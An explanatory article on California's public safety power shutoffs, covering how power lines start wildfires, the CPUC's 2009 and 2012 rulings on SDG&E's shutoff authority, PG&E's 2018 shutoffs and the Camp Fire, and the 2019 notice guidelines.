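# California's public safety power shutoffs as a precedent for deliberately cutting electricity

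## How power lines start wildfires and how a safety shutoff works

A public safety power shutoff is a planned power cut by an electric utility to prevent its lines from starting a wildfire. The utility switches off the lines to an area in dry, windy weather and restores power after the wind drops and crews have checked the equipment. California's private utilities have used these shutoffs since 2012, and on a mass scale since 2019.

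Cutting power in a windstorm can prevent a live line from starting a fire that burns down a town, but it can also leave a sick person without medical equipment or a whole valley without phones. The California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee, in *Utility Wildfire Preparedness and Response* (2025), described the choice as a dilemma with a safety concern on either side. The shutoffs also bear on the broader question of whether anyone may deliberately black out a community to prevent a danger unrelated to power lines.

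### How a line starts a fire

Most high-voltage overhead wires are bare metal, insulated by their distance from one another, the trees and the ground. A strong wind can close any of those gaps. When current jumps across, it makes an arc, a discharge through the air that reaches thousands of degrees. *Distribution feeder caused wildfires* (Russell, Benner and Wischkaemper, 2012) explains that an arc can light dry grass directly and can also spray molten metal. Aluminum is the worst for this, since particles about 1.5 millimeters across can land well away from the line, still burning.

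Power lines can start a wildfire when wind swings two wires into each other. A fault elsewhere on the same circuit can also start one, because the surge of current creates magnetic forces that can push wires together a mile or more away. Russell and colleagues recorded five of these fault-induced clashes on one stretch of line in 50 months.

Russell and colleagues cite an estimate that falling trees and branches account for 80 percent of vegetation problems on power systems. These trees often stand outside the strip of land that the utility controls, so even diligent trimming leaves much of the hazard in place. A branch can also damage a line slowly. In November 2004, one came to rest across a line's two wires and arced on and off for about 24 hours. An automatic switch repeatedly cut the power and restored it every time but the last. None of the 140 customers on the line complained before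 the wire burned through and fell.

Fuses and circuit breakers are meant to cut power to a fallen wire, but they respond to a large rush of current, and a wire on the ground may draw very little. According to the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *How Do Powerlines Cause Wildfires?*, they fail to trip in as many as 30 percent of cases in which a single live wire breaks and falls. The wire can then arc for tens of minutes, commonly until a customer reports the outage.

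Old hardware is the remaining cause. A circuit can have thousands of clamps, switches and insulators, far too many to test often. A part that has been deteriorating unnoticed may break in high wind, as a hook on a transmission tower did before the Camp Fire of 2018.

From 2011 to 2020, power lines owned by California's private utilities ignited about 9 percent of the state's wildfires but 36 percent of its most destructive ones, according to state figures that the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee cited in *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026). Nationally, *Current Best Practices on Wildfire Risk Reduction* (Coleman, Chini and colleagues, 2026) attributes 2.4 percent of wildfire ignitions and 3.9 percent of the burned area to utilities, and says the high cost of these fires is partly due to where they burn.

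### The winds that break lines and spread fires

In California, the wildfire danger from power lines depends at least as much on the weather as on the location. The wind that knocks branches onto the lines also spreads the fires that result, and it comes when the land is driest.

In summer, the wind mostly blows in off the Pacific, cool and moist. As the days shorten, cold, heavy air builds up over the Great Basin, the high desert east of the Sierra Nevada, and flows toward lower pressure at the coast. This air grows warmer, drier and faster as it runs down the mountainsides, and it can carry an ember hundreds or thousands of feet, according to KQED's *The Winds That Prompted the California Power Shutoffs Are Fairly Typical*. The Los Angeles Times's *What are Diablo winds* (2019) explains that in the north, the air then crosses the Central Valley and heats up again as it descends from the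 Coast Range.

Southern Californians call these winds Santa Anas. The northern winds have several names, and "Diablo winds" is now the most common in the press. *Twenty-first century California, USA, wildfires* credits that name to newspaper reporters covering a fire in 1991. The two winds are regional events and do not coincide.

Santa Ana winds do not start fires on their own. In *Ignitions explain more than climate or weather in driving Santa Ana Wind fires*, Keeley, Guzman-Morales and colleagues (2021) found that more than three quarters of Santa Ana episodes produced no fire. People or their equipment started every fire, and failing power lines were the leading cause in the most recent decade. The number of ignitions predicted the area burned better than any other variable in their models, though the models explained only 40 to 50 percent of the variation in area burned. The likely reason,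 according to *Ignitions and wind speed are strongest drivers*, a USGS summary of the same research, is that more ignitions raise the odds that one will escape the first firefighters to reach it.

In principle, that is about as strong a case as one could make for switching off the lines. Keeley and colleagues concluded instead that utilities should maintain their lines better and that planners should watch where towns grow. A shutoff also removes only one source of ignition, so cars, campfires and arsonists can still start fires.

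The public usually learns of such weather through a red flag warning, which the National Weather Service issues when strong wind, low humidity and dry vegetation occur together. Utilities take this forecast of fire danger into account when deciding whether to cut power, but it does not require them to do so.

### The companies, their regulator and their customers

Most of the history of the shutoffs involves three investor-owned companies. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves much of northern and central California, Southern California Edison (Edison) serves much of the south outside the city of Los Angeles, and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) serves the area around San Diego.

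The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates all three. It approves their rates, and it sets and enforces the rules for shutoffs. According to the CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*, two sections of the state's Public Utilities Code authorize these companies, and three much smaller ones, to turn off power to protect the public. Each utility decides for itself when to cut power, and the CPUC can judge afterwards whether the decision was reasonable. About a quarter of Californians buy their electricity from publicly owned utilities or rural cooperatives instead. As of early 2025, the state did not require publicly owned utilities to cut power ahead of a windstorm.

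Transmission lines carry power at high voltage over long distances, and distribution lines carry it from there to streets and houses. The distribution network is made up of circuits, each a group of local lines fed by a single source. Many circuits have switches that let the utility turn off one segment alone. The more segments a circuit has, the fewer people lose power when the utility shuts off the line on a dangerous ridge.

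Utilities count metered accounts when they report how many "customers" lost power. A family of five is one customer, and so is an apartment building whose tenants share a master meter. The number of people without power is therefore usually larger than the published figure and can't be calculated exactly from it.

The companies also have money at stake. Under inverse condemnation, a doctrine of California law, a utility can owe compensation for property that its equipment burns even if it was not negligent. The courts base the doctrine on the state constitution, which requires just compensation when private property is taken for public use, and they apply it to private companies that serve the public. It was still in force in September 2026, when lawmakers had just rejected Governor Gavin Newsom's plan to limit what utilities must pay (ABC News, *California Legislature to vote on wildfire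 reforms*, 2026).

### One shutoff from forecast to restoration

PG&E describes its shutoff procedure in *Wildfire Safety Power Outages* (2023), a guide for the public. The other companies follow broadly the same sequence of steps.

A safety shutoff starts with a forecast, up to five days ahead. PG&E's meteorologists combine the expected wind and humidity with estimates of the moisture left in grass and dead wood. Every day an outside firm, Technosylva, uses these data to simulate more than 100 million fires and show where a spark might grow into a fire that crews could not stop.

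The company then chooses which circuits to shut off. PG&E divides its territory into more than 45,000 small cells and estimates, hour by hour, how likely the equipment in each is to fail and how bad the resulting fire would be. It looks first at distribution lines, which are closer to communities and generally more vulnerable to wind, and reviews transmission lines separately. The outage can reach well beyond the dangerous weather, because a line that crosses the windy area may also supply a town on the far side where the weather is calm. If the shutoff includes a transmission line, the utility must also tell the state's main grid operator so that the operator can keep the rest of the system stable. This notice typically comes two to three days ahead, according to the California ISO's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS) program* (2025).

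Utilities send warnings in a fixed order, starting with public safety partners 48 to 72 hours before the cut if the forecast allows. These partners include emergency responders, water and communications companies, and state bodies such as the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Customers should get a phone call, text or email one to two days ahead and another in the last few hours. Medical Baseline customers, households that pay less for power because someone there has a qualifying medical need for it, receive extra alerts, and a utility may send someone to the door.

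These are targets, and changes in the weather can prevent a utility from meeting them. PG&E told customers in 2026 that a change in the forecast could delay the first alert until the day of the shutoff. Preparations also do not always end in a shutoff. In October 2022, PG&E prepared for a windstorm but left the power on.

If conditions on the day match the forecast, the utility opens switches to cut power to the line, which regulators call de-energizing it. The wires still swing in the wind, but without current they don't spark when they hit each other or a branch falls on them.

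When the wind drops, hours or days later, the utility checks its weather stations and cameras. Once it is satisfied that the danger has passed, it gives the weather all-clear, which sends out patrols but does not yet restore power.

Power stays off because nobody yet knows whether the line is damaged. Damage to a live line often causes a surge of current or trips a breaker. A dead line gives no such sign, so a branch lying across two wires can go unnoticed until someone inspects the line. If the utility restores power too soon, that branch may start the kind of fire the shutoff was meant to prevent, because the vegetation is still dry. The utility cannot rely on breakers to cut the power again, since a fallen wire often draws too little current to trip them. Investigators concluded that re-energized broken lines started the fire that destroyed Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, although the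 outage there was not a safety shutoff.

After a shutoff, crews inspect every circuit that the utility turned off. PG&E reported 442 instances of damage or hazard on its lines after five shutoffs in 2021, though its patrols found none after one of them, in September. The company regards each instance as a potential ignition, but it is hard to know how many would have started a fire.

Patrols take time, especially in steep or roadless areas. PG&E says that crews doing similar inspections after a line trips automatically may be unable to work safely in such areas at night. If the wind dies down at dusk, customers can therefore be left without power for another night.

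The utility restores power as crews clear the lines and make repairs. The Commission requires it to finish within 24 hours of the end of the event unless that would be unsafe, so a customer can wait a full day after the wind dies down without the utility breaking the rule. When a second windstorm is close behind the first, Edison tries to restore power between them, even for a few hours, though it may have to cut power again. Afterwards the utility must send the Commission a post-event report on what it did and why.

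### Other ways to lose power

Rolling blackouts are used when demand for electricity is at risk of exceeding supply. The grid operator orders utilities to reduce load, and they cut power to one block of customers after another, each for a short time, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. In a safety shutoff, there may be plenty of electricity but no safe way to deliver it. A safety shutoff can lead to rolling blackouts, since losing a transmission line may unbalance the grid and force cuts to customers far from the wind. But most safety shutoffs involve only distribution lines, and the utility manages the effects locally.

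A safety shutoff cuts power to many customers at once, including those who have never missed a payment, whereas a disconnection for an unpaid bill affects one account and the customer can end it by paying.

An automatic trip is the easiest to confuse with a shutoff because it can also prevent a fire. All power systems have devices that cut the current after a fault. In fire season, California utilities make some of these devices far more sensitive. With these fast-trip settings, PG&E's equipment can turn off a line within a tenth of a second of a fault, such as a branch falling on the line. By 2023, the company had the settings in place on about 44,000 miles of line serving 1.8 million customers.

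Coleman and colleagues call such targeted cuts a more precise alternative to widespread shutoffs. They affect only customers on the line with the fault, while a shutoff blacks out a whole area because of a forecast. But a fast trip happens after the fault has begun, so it limits the spark but cannot guarantee that there won't be one. PG&E also cannot warn customers before a fast trip, because it doesn't know which line a branch will hit. After a trip, as after a shutoff, its crews must patrol the line before restoring power.

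## 2007 to 2012: San Diego's plan, its rejection and the first legal test

In October 2007, Santa Ana winds drove three large fires through San Diego County, and state investigators concluded that SDG&E's lines had started them. The Witch and Guejito fires merged and burned nearly 198,000 acres, and the Rice fire burned more than 9,000. Together they destroyed about 1,870 buildings and killed two people, according to *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan*, the central chapter of the CPUC's 2009 ruling on the plan SDG&E proposed after the fires. KPBS (2009), San Diego's public broadcaster, reported that by August 2009 SDG&E had agreed to pay about $740 million to settle lawsuits over the fires.

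In December 2008, SDG&E asked the Commission to approve a plan for cutting power in dangerous weather. It also wanted to change Tariff Rule 14, the part of its terms of service that limits its liability for outages. The new wording would have freed it from paying for any harm customers suffered in a shutoff, according to the CPUC's *Summary of SDG&E's Application*.

### The plan

SDG&E drew up 17 shutoff areas in the county's fire-prone backcountry and assigned a weather station to each. It would cut power to an area when five conditions held there at once, which the CPUC's *Summary of SDG&E's Community Fire Safety Program* lists:

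- The water in living plants weighed no more than 75 percent of their dry weight.
- The water in dead wood weighed no more than 10 percent of its dry weight.
- Relative humidity was 20 percent or lower.
- The National Weather Service had declared a red flag warning for wind or low humidity.
- At the height of a pole top, sustained wind reached 35 mph, or gusts reached 55 mph with sustained wind of 30 mph.

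The areas held 59,130 customers and about 130,000 people, roughly 4 percent of the population SDG&E served. The company expected each outage to last 12 to 72 hours. It was also rebuilding some lines to withstand gusts of 85 mph, but it would have shut those off at the same wind speeds as the old ones.

SDG&E would have made recorded calls to customers four to six hours before a shutoff and again two to three hours before, far less warning than utilities now aim to give. It offered to open shelters, drive people on life support to medical facilities, give $250 debit cards to poorer and medically vulnerable customers, and lend six large generators to water agencies.

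SDG&E applied its triggers to old weather records to estimate how often it would shut off power. It would have done so on 14 days in about eight years. On the worst day, October 22, 2007, about 90,000 people would have lost power.

### The objections

Edison was the only party to the case that supported the plan. The opponents included telephone and cable companies, schools, water districts, the state farm bureau, consumer and disability groups, and two divisions of the Commission's own staff. The county sheriff, the county emergency office and the state fire agency also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC rejects San Diego utility's plan to turn off power*. However, the president of the county's fire chiefs' association backed the plan.

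Most of the objections concerned what would happen if a fire broke out while the power was off. The water districts had 39 critical pumping stations without backup power, and firefighters could drain the local tanks within hours. Had the plan been in effect in October 2007, SDG&E would have cut power to more than 30 of those stations at once, and six generators would not have been nearly enough. Telephone companies warned that batteries at their network sites would start to run down after 4 to 12 hours. AT&T added that about 37 percent of households had only cordless phones on their landlines, and these phones stop working as soon as the power goes off. Without phone service, people might be unable to report a fire or receive an evacuation order.

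The 65 public schools in the shutoff areas served nearly 20,000 students and had no backup power. During a shutoff, their phones would fail and some would lose their well water. The schools also feared losing state money for every day they closed. Disability advocates pointed to 902 Medical Baseline customers, 590 of them on life support, for whom evacuation was itself dangerous. SDG&E would pay for transport to a hospital but not for care there.

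These problems could have combined in the town of Ramona. The Witch fire started nearby at 12:35 p.m. on October 21, 2007. Under the plan, SDG&E would have cut the town's power at 8:58 that evening. Automated evacuation calls went out 16 minutes later, and residents left while their lights and phones still worked.

Opponents also said SDG&E was protecting itself, because the plan would reduce the fires it might have to pay for and increase the ones it would not. That motive does not by itself discredit the plan, since a company that pays for its fires has a good reason to prevent them. But with Tariff Rule 14 rewritten, SDG&E alone would have decided when to impose outages, and it would have borne little of their cost.

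### Why the Commission refused

SDG&E intended to start the plan on September 1, 2009, whether or not the Commission had ruled, according to East County Magazine's *CPUC Pulls Plug on SDG&E Plan to Shut Off Power* (2009). Opponents asked for a restraining order, which the commissioners granted in August, three to two. John Bohn, who voted against the order, did not want to relieve SDG&E of "the responsibility and the liability" for such a decision. On September 10, the Commission rejected the plan four to one. The dissenter, Timothy Simon, had proposed a trial until the end of the year under tough restrictions.

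In this ruling, Decision 09-09-030, the CPUC began from "a strong presumption that power should stay on." SDG&E had to show that shutoffs would reduce the total number of wildfires, from any cause, that started in dangerous weather, and that the benefits outweighed the harm to people without power. The commissioners found that it had shown neither.

On the first test, they reasoned that 90,000 people without electricity for a day would light tens of thousands of candles, lanterns, camp stoves and barbecues, and start generators. Power lines caused only about 3 percent of wildfires in Southern California and 1 percent of those larger than 100 acres, so even a small increase in fires from other causes could cancel the gain. The Commission concluded that the plan would more likely than not increase ignitions.

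This was the weakest part of the ruling. The Commission had no data on fires that people start during shutoffs. It relied on statewide counts of equipment fires, which listed 671 from generators, grills, fireplaces and similar equipment and 343 from power lines, and it conceded in a footnote that nobody knew how many had become wildfires. Counting ignitions also gives a barbecue fire the same weight as one started by a live wire falling into dry brush in high wind. SDG&E had linked 13 fires since 2003 to wind and its lines. The three in October 2007 burned more than 207,000 acres, while the other ten burned 145 acres in total.

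The Commission had a stronger case on the second test. SDG&E had submitted no cost-benefit analysis, and argued that it didn't need one because the plan was about public safety. The commissioners answered that an outage also endangers the public, by stopping traffic signals, water pumps and life support. Most fires would still start from other causes, and some would burn into towns that SDG&E had blacked out.

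By SDG&E's own account, the plan would have prevented the Guejito and Rice fires of 2007 but not the Witch fire. The Commission was still investigating all three and would not assume their causes. SDG&E also said that changing the settings of its reclosers, a cheaper measure, would have prevented the Witch fire. Reclosers are switches that cut power after a fault and then automatically try to restore it. With automatic restoration turned off, a damaged line stays off until someone inspects it.

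The one precedent was a temporary shutoff program that Edison began on its own initiative in 2003, after bark beetles had killed huge numbers of trees. The Commission approved it later. Edison used the program once, in October 2003, cutting power to about 4,000 customers around Idyllwild for 26 hours. Crews then found trees on the lines in six places. Edison ended the program in 2005, once the dead trees were gone. The Commission took this to mean that shutoffs might suit an emergency but not winds that return every year.

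The refusal was "without prejudice", so SDG&E could apply again. The Commission told the utility to work with its opponents on a fire-prevention program and to support any new shutoff plan with a cost-benefit study.

### The authority that remained

The same ruling left SDG&E free to cut power in an emergency. The Commission said that sections 451 and 399.2(a) of the Public Utilities Code already required the company to do so when necessary to protect the public. It gave the example of a Santa Ana wind stronger than the lines were built for, threatening to topple them onto dry brush. But the ruling denied SDG&E approval in advance, and with it any assurance about liability.

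SDG&E's legal position was now unclear. Michael Shames of the Utility Consumers' Action Network told Voice of San Diego (2009) that it was "not legally clear" whether a utility could cut power before a fire had begun. Sophie Akins, a lawyer for some of the schools and water districts, thought SDG&E could do so at any time but would be liable if there was no emergency. The rejected plan had included phone calls, shelters and generators, but SDG&E had no stated duty to provide any of them when it used its emergency authority to cut power.

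SDG&E soon told participants in the talks that it planned to use this authority when gusts exceeded 56 mph, the speed for which it had designed most of its lines, and there were other signs of fire danger. The rejected plan had set the gust threshold at 55 mph.

In September 2010, the group Disability Rights Advocates petitioned the Commission to require warnings and help for customers whenever SDG&E cut power for safety, saying the company had refused to commit to either. SDG&E replied that the petition was unnecessary because the law already implied a duty to provide notice and help where feasible. Because SDG&E had conceded the duty, the Commission could easily put it in writing.

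### The 2012 decision, step by step

The Commission ruled on the petition on April 19, 2012, in *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030*, which is numbered 12-04-024. It first confirmed that the authority to shut off power comes from Sections 451 and 399.2(a). Section 451 requires every utility to provide the service and equipment "necessary to promote the safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of its customers and the public. Section 399.2(a) requires electric companies to run their local grids safely and reliably and, subject to the Commission's authority, makes them responsible for those grids, including "service turnons and turnoffs". The Commission inferred from these sections that a company must switch off its system when safety requires it.

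The next question was how hard the wind had to blow. Two divisions of the Commission's staff wanted to forbid shutoffs below 91 mph, and their argument turned on the state's construction rules. Those rules start from a wind pressure of 8 pounds per square foot on a pole. The Commission converted pressure to speed with the formula

pressure = 0.00256 × (speed in mph)²

which gives 56 mph. A new wooden pole of the highest grade must be four times as strong as that. Because pressure rises with the square of the speed, four times the pressure means twice the speed, or 112 mph. The owner must replace the pole when its safety factor falls to 2.67, which corresponds to 91 mph. The staff argued that a pole that must not fail below 91 mph gives no reason to cut power at 56.

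SDG&E and Edison answered that the extra strength was a margin to allow for variation in wood. SDG&E estimated that between 30 and 68 of every million of its highest-grade poles would fail in 60 mph winds, and between about 2,700 and 9,800 in 90 mph winds. The Commission thought these rates were probably too high but that the danger was real. It declined to settle what the construction rules meant, and it refused to ban shutoffs below 91 mph, calling such a ban "extremely dangerous". It also did not make 56 mph an automatic trigger, and said SDG&E should normally keep the power on above that speed and cut it only as a last resort.

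The Commission then listed what it might consider in judging whether a shutoff was reasonable:

1. SDG&E must show that the shutoff was necessary for public safety, against a strong presumption that power should stay on.
2. It should use other measures first where it can, such as disabling reclosers or making line protection more sensitive.
3. It must reasonably believe that there is an imminent and significant risk of wind toppling its lines onto very dry vegetation. Relevant evidence includes the wind, the condition of the poles, the dryness of the plants and any red flag warning.
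4. It should take feasible steps to warn and protect customers.
5. The Commission may weigh anything else that seems appropriate.

SDG&E also had to give as much notice as feasible, so that hospitals, water agencies and people on life support could carry out their own emergency plans. The Commission set no minimum notice period. The company had to tell the Commission's safety director within 12 hours of a shutoff and send a full report, verified by a company officer, within 10 business days after it ended.

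SDG&E did not need to apply for permission before a shutoff, and the cost-benefit study ordered in 2009 did not apply to this use of its authority. The Commission could choose to review a shutoff, but only afterward. It could then decide whether the shutoff was reasonable and whether Tariff Rule 14 protected SDG&E from claims.

### Testing the reasoning

The duty to run a safe system was now being read as authority to shut off power, although the Legislature had written neither section for that purpose. In 2009, in *Commission Jurisdiction and Standard of Review*, the CPUC had treated section 451 as a duty to supply electricity and asked whether SDG&E "should be relieved of its duty". The law review article *A (Dangerous) New Normal* (2021) argues that a broad shutoff power undermines the sections it rests on, because they call for reliable as well as safe service.

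A utility needs some authority to cut power without applying for permission first. The Commission's example was a car hitting a utility pole, where the company may shut off the current until crews have repaired the pole. In that case the damage has already happened, at a known spot. A windstorm shutoff relies on a judgment that damage is likely, and most of the lines it turns off would have survived the storm. The wording of the two sections can be read to cover windstorm shutoffs too, but it doesn't have to be.

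The practical argument for leaving the decision to SDG&E was that only the company knew its equipment well enough to decide in real time. This is a good reason not to require approval for each shutoff, but it does little to justify doing without approved rules, which SDG&E itself had requested in 2008.

The standard of proof also changed. In 2009, SDG&E had to prove beforehand that shutoffs would reduce fires overall and do more good than harm, whereas after 2012 it needed a reasonable belief that its lines were about to fall. The Commission neither repeated nor retracted its earlier finding that shutoffs would probably cause more fires than they prevented.

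If a utility may cut power when its lines are likely to fail, a utility with weaker lines may cut power more often. The factors reduce this problem because they include alternatives and the condition of the poles, but only if someone conducts a review. A second problem is that Tariff Rule 14 excuses a utility for outages from causes "not within its control", which does not clearly describe a shutoff the utility chose to make. The Commission left for a future case whether the rule covers deliberate shutoffs.

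### How SDG&E used the power

The Commission's tally of shutoffs, published with its *PSPS Post-Event Reports*, begins in October 2013, a year and a half after the decision. Its archive, *ARCHIVED PSPS Post-Event Reports 2017-2023*, lists two reports from SDG&E for December 2017 and five for 2018. One report can cover several days and many circuits.

Over these years, SDG&E improved its weather monitoring and added equipment that let it isolate and black out smaller parts of its network, according to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting De-Energization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019). Edison used the same legal authority, but the duties attached to it applied only to SDG&E until the CPUC extended them to the other private utilities in 2018.

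The reports show that the reasons given for a shutoff could go beyond the 2012 factors. SDG&E explained its January 2018 shutoffs by citing extreme wind, low humidity and dry vegetation, as the decision required, but it also cited "longer-term system reliability", which is not among the listed factors.

CPUC staff reviewed SDG&E's December 2017 shutoffs factor by factor (CPUC, 2018), but in June 2021 the commissioners acknowledged that they had not yet examined whether any utility's decision to cut power was reasonable (reproduced in CPUC, *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules*, 2022). The Commission had first claimed the right to judge such decisions nearly 12 years earlier, in its 2009 ruling.

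## 2017 to mid-2019: deadly fires take shutoffs statewide and bring notice duties

In October 2017, fires in the wine country north of San Francisco killed 44 people, and state investigators blamed PG&E's equipment for 17 of the fires. PG&E had resisted safety shutoffs for years but reversed its position after these fires, according to Carrier Management (2018), an insurance trade publication.

The Commission acted too, after a season that had produced five of the 20 most destructive fires ever recorded where California's towns meet wildland.

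### Resolution ESRB-8

On July 12, 2018, the Commission adopted Resolution ESRB-8, which extended SDG&E's 2012 shutoff rules to every private electric utility in the state. The rules covered justifying shutoffs, warning customers, limiting harm and reporting afterwards.

The resolution also made those rules stricter. Before using shutoffs in an area, a utility had to meet with the communities it might black out. It had 30 days to send the Commission a plan for warning and helping customers, and 90 days to hold workshops. It had to help the operators of critical facilities work out whether they needed backup power. If it gave less than two hours' notice of a shutoff, it had to explain why. It also had to file a report whenever it warned people of a shutoff and then left the power on.

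In its announcement, which YubaNet (2018) published, the Commission listed factors that bear on the decision to cut power:

- the moisture in vegetation
- local humidity and wind
- the firefighters and aircraft available
- fires already burning that show how dangerous conditions are
- information from fire agencies, the National Weather Service and the U.S. Forest Service

The list had no thresholds or weights, so each utility still set its own criteria. The 2012 factors had focused on whether wind would blow a line down onto dry vegetation. Firefighting capacity is different because it affects how bad a fire would be, not whether a line will start one.

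In September 2018, a state law, Senate Bill 901, required electric utilities to include shutoff procedures in their annual wildfire plans. The procedures had to account for the effects on first responders, health and communications. The law gave shutoffs a legal basis beyond the Commission's reading of two general sections of the code.

### PG&E's first shutoff

PG&E contacted more than 570,000 homes and businesses on lines that ran through areas of extreme fire threat, to tell them it might cut their power. In the report it filed after its first shutoff, PG&E (2018) said that no single factor was decisive and that its criteria included a red flag warning, humidity of about 20 percent or less, sustained wind above about 25 mph with gusts above about 45 mph, dry vegetation and observations from crews.

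Those wind speeds were well below the 56 mph that SDG&E and the Commission's staff had argued over in 2012. PG&E worried mainly about trees and branches hitting its wires, which can happen in winds that a sound pole easily withstands. This made shutoffs possible in much more ordinary weather.

On Friday, October 12, 2018, forecasts showed dangerous weather, but not conditions that warranted a shutoff. By Saturday morning the predicted winds had strengthened. PG&E's fire potential index, its score for how likely a spark is to become a large fire, now indicated "extreme-plus" danger. At about 10 p.m. that night, the company began calling, texting and emailing about 97,000 customers in 12 counties. It started switching off lines about 22 hours later, on Sunday evening, and cut power to about 60,000 of those customers in seven counties.

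PG&E gave the all-clear at 8 a.m. on Monday. Over 300 field workers and 13 helicopters then patrolled more than 3,400 miles of line. About 40,000 customers had power again by midnight and nearly all the others by late Tuesday. The last three dozen waited until Wednesday morning, up to 60 hours after PG&E had cut them off.

The patrols found 18 cases of wind damage to equipment, 15 of them apparently caused by falling vegetation. They also found five other hazards, such as branches lying across wires. Within ten days of the shutoff, customers had filed 146 claims, 102 of them for lost food. PG&E said it would not reimburse anyone, because it had cut the power for safety.

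The state's emergency, fire and utility officials wrote to the three utilities on October 26 about the information the state needed during shutoffs. Martinez, Singh and Speirs (2018) replied for the companies in *Public Safety Power Shut-Off Letter* on November 2, six days before the Camp Fire started. They offered to provide the information but wanted talks first, so that their "operational and legal responsibilities are not unduly restricted".

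### The Camp Fire and the cancelled shutoff

PG&E opened its emergency center on November 6, 2018, because forecasts showed strong wind and very dry air for November 8. Over two days it told about 70,000 customers in parts of nine counties that it might cut their power, according to Utility Dive. It expected sustained winds of 20 to 30 mph and gusts of up to 45 mph, close to its criteria for a shutoff.

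At about 6:15 a.m. on November 8, the Caribou-Palermo transmission line failed near Pulga, in the hills of Butte County. A hook on a nearly century-old tower had snapped, and the live cable swung against the steel and arced, according to state investigations reported by KQED (2019). The arcing started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The fire killed 85 people, burned 153,336 acres and destroyed 18,804 buildings, according to UPI (2019).

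PG&E did not decide whether to cut the power until about 1 p.m., more than six hours after the fire began. It told the Commission that by then "winds were decreasing" and it no longer expected conditions to approach its criteria, according to KTVU's *PG&E tells CPUC winds in Butte Co. didn't warrant pre-fire power shutoff*. The company called off the shutoff and notified the customers it had warned.

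The shutoff would probably not have prevented the fire even if PG&E had gone ahead. Carrier Management reported that the plan did not cover the line that failed, because PG&E switched off only distribution lines. However, PG&E's own report shows that it had cut eight transmission lines in October, all of them 60-kilovolt lines. Caribou-Palermo, the line that failed, carried 115 kilovolts.

A distribution line did start a second fire that morning. Cal Fire, the state fire agency, traced it to vegetation touching PG&E's wires near Concow Road. A shutoff there might have prevented the second fire, but the first soon overran it, so Paradise would still have been in danger.

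Michael Wara, who directs a climate and energy policy program at Stanford, thought the wind where the fire started had exceeded PG&E's shutoff threshold. "Not meeting the shutoff criteria is not evidence of safety," he wrote in a post quoted in Greentech Media's *Why PG&E Didn’t Cut the Power to Possibly Prevent California’s Deadliest Wildfire*. He told Carrier Management that a utility should set its threshold below the level where danger begins. That is sound advice for any threshold based on a forecast, but a lower wind threshold would not have helped if the shutoff plan left out the line that failed.

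Better maintenance would have prevented the fire without cutting off anyone's power, and replacing one worn hook could have been enough. The Commission's investigators blamed years of inadequate inspections and found that PG&E had not examined the tower closely despite signs of possible problems.

PG&E's shares lost 45 percent of their value in less than three weeks. In January 2019 the company filed for bankruptcy, facing claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires that it estimated could exceed $30 billion. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, KPBS reported.

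After the Camp Fire, PG&E had a strong financial reason to cut power more readily. Inverse condemnation exposed it to billions of dollars in claims for a fire, whereas it had refused to pay even for spoiled food after its October shutoff.

### What "last resort" means

The Commission opened a proceeding on shutoffs in December 2018 and adopted its first set of guidelines, Decision 19-05-042, on May 30, 2019. It wanted them in place for that year's fire season and put off many of the harder questions. Utilities carried out shutoffs under the guidelines as early as June 9, according to Nossaman's *New De-Energization Guidelines Implemented Just in Time for the 2019 Wildfire Season* (2019).

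The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a party to the case, had argued that wildfire danger alone should never justify a shutoff. The guidelines fit that view, since their only stated purpose for a shutoff is to keep utility equipment from igniting a wildfire.

A utility may use a shutoff only as "a measure of last resort" and must justify choosing it over other measures. It is difficult to decide which other measures count. On the day of a windstorm, a utility can adjust its equipment settings and send out observers, but it has no time to bury its lines or catch up on ten years of tree trimming. Almost any shutoff can look like a last resort the night before a storm, though far fewer do if the alternatives include work the utility could have done in earlier years. The Commission told utilities to keep strengthening their lines so that they would need fewer and smaller shutoffs, but it did not say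 how much of this work a utility must finish before it can call a shutoff a last resort.

The Commission also declined to set a common weather threshold. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, wanted utilities to meet fixed thresholds before cutting power, and argued that they "should not have unbounded discretion" over an essential service. Edison opposed thresholds because the decision was complex and conditions could change quickly. The Commission required each company to publish the wind speeds and other conditions it considers, but let companies depart from them.

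The guidelines forbid a utility from cutting power "solely" to reduce its liability. The rule would be hard to enforce because any shutoff that prevents a fire also spares the company from paying for the damage. A utility acting mostly to limit its liability could still point to a real safety benefit.

### Who hears first

The Commission defined public safety partners, who hear first, as:

- local, state and federal emergency responders, including hospital emergency facilities
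- water, wastewater and communications providers
- publicly owned utilities and electric cooperatives that the shutoff would affect
- community choice aggregators, the local public agencies that buy electricity for residents
- the Commission, Cal Fire and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services

Critical facilities are a separate and wider group of places essential to public safety. The interim list included police and fire stations, schools, jails, hospitals, nursing homes, dialysis centers, water plants, cell sites and some chemical plants. It left out doctors' offices, and the Commission removed licensed daycare centers from the final version.

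Some critical facilities, such as water and communications companies, get the earliest warning because they are also public safety partners. Others, such as schools and dialysis centers, may hear only when other customers do, though utilities can choose to tell them sooner. Utilities must also help critical facilities plan for outages and, in some cases, supply generators to those that are poorly prepared. The Commission postponed deciding who should pay for backup power.

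Only public safety partners can ask for a delay, for instance because firefighters need pumps to keep running. The utility makes the final decision.

### The notice timetable

The Commission used "must" for some notices and "should, whenever possible" for the number of hours in advance.

| Time | Who receives notice | Duty or target |
|---|---|---|
| When the utility opens its emergency center for a possible shutoff or decides that one is likely, whichever comes first | Public safety partners | Duty |
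| 48 to 72 hours before | Public safety partners and neighboring jurisdictions that may lose power | Target |
| 24 to 48 hours before | All other affected customers | Target |
| 1 to 4 hours before | All affected customers | Target, "if possible" |
| When the shutoff begins | All affected customers | Duty |
| Just before restoration begins | All affected customers | Duty to give notice as restoration begins; giving it just before is a target |
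| When restoration is complete | All affected customers | Duty |

Utilities must also give notice when they decide to cut the power. A utility that misses an advance-notice target must explain why in its post-event report, and the Commission can then judge whether meeting the target was possible.

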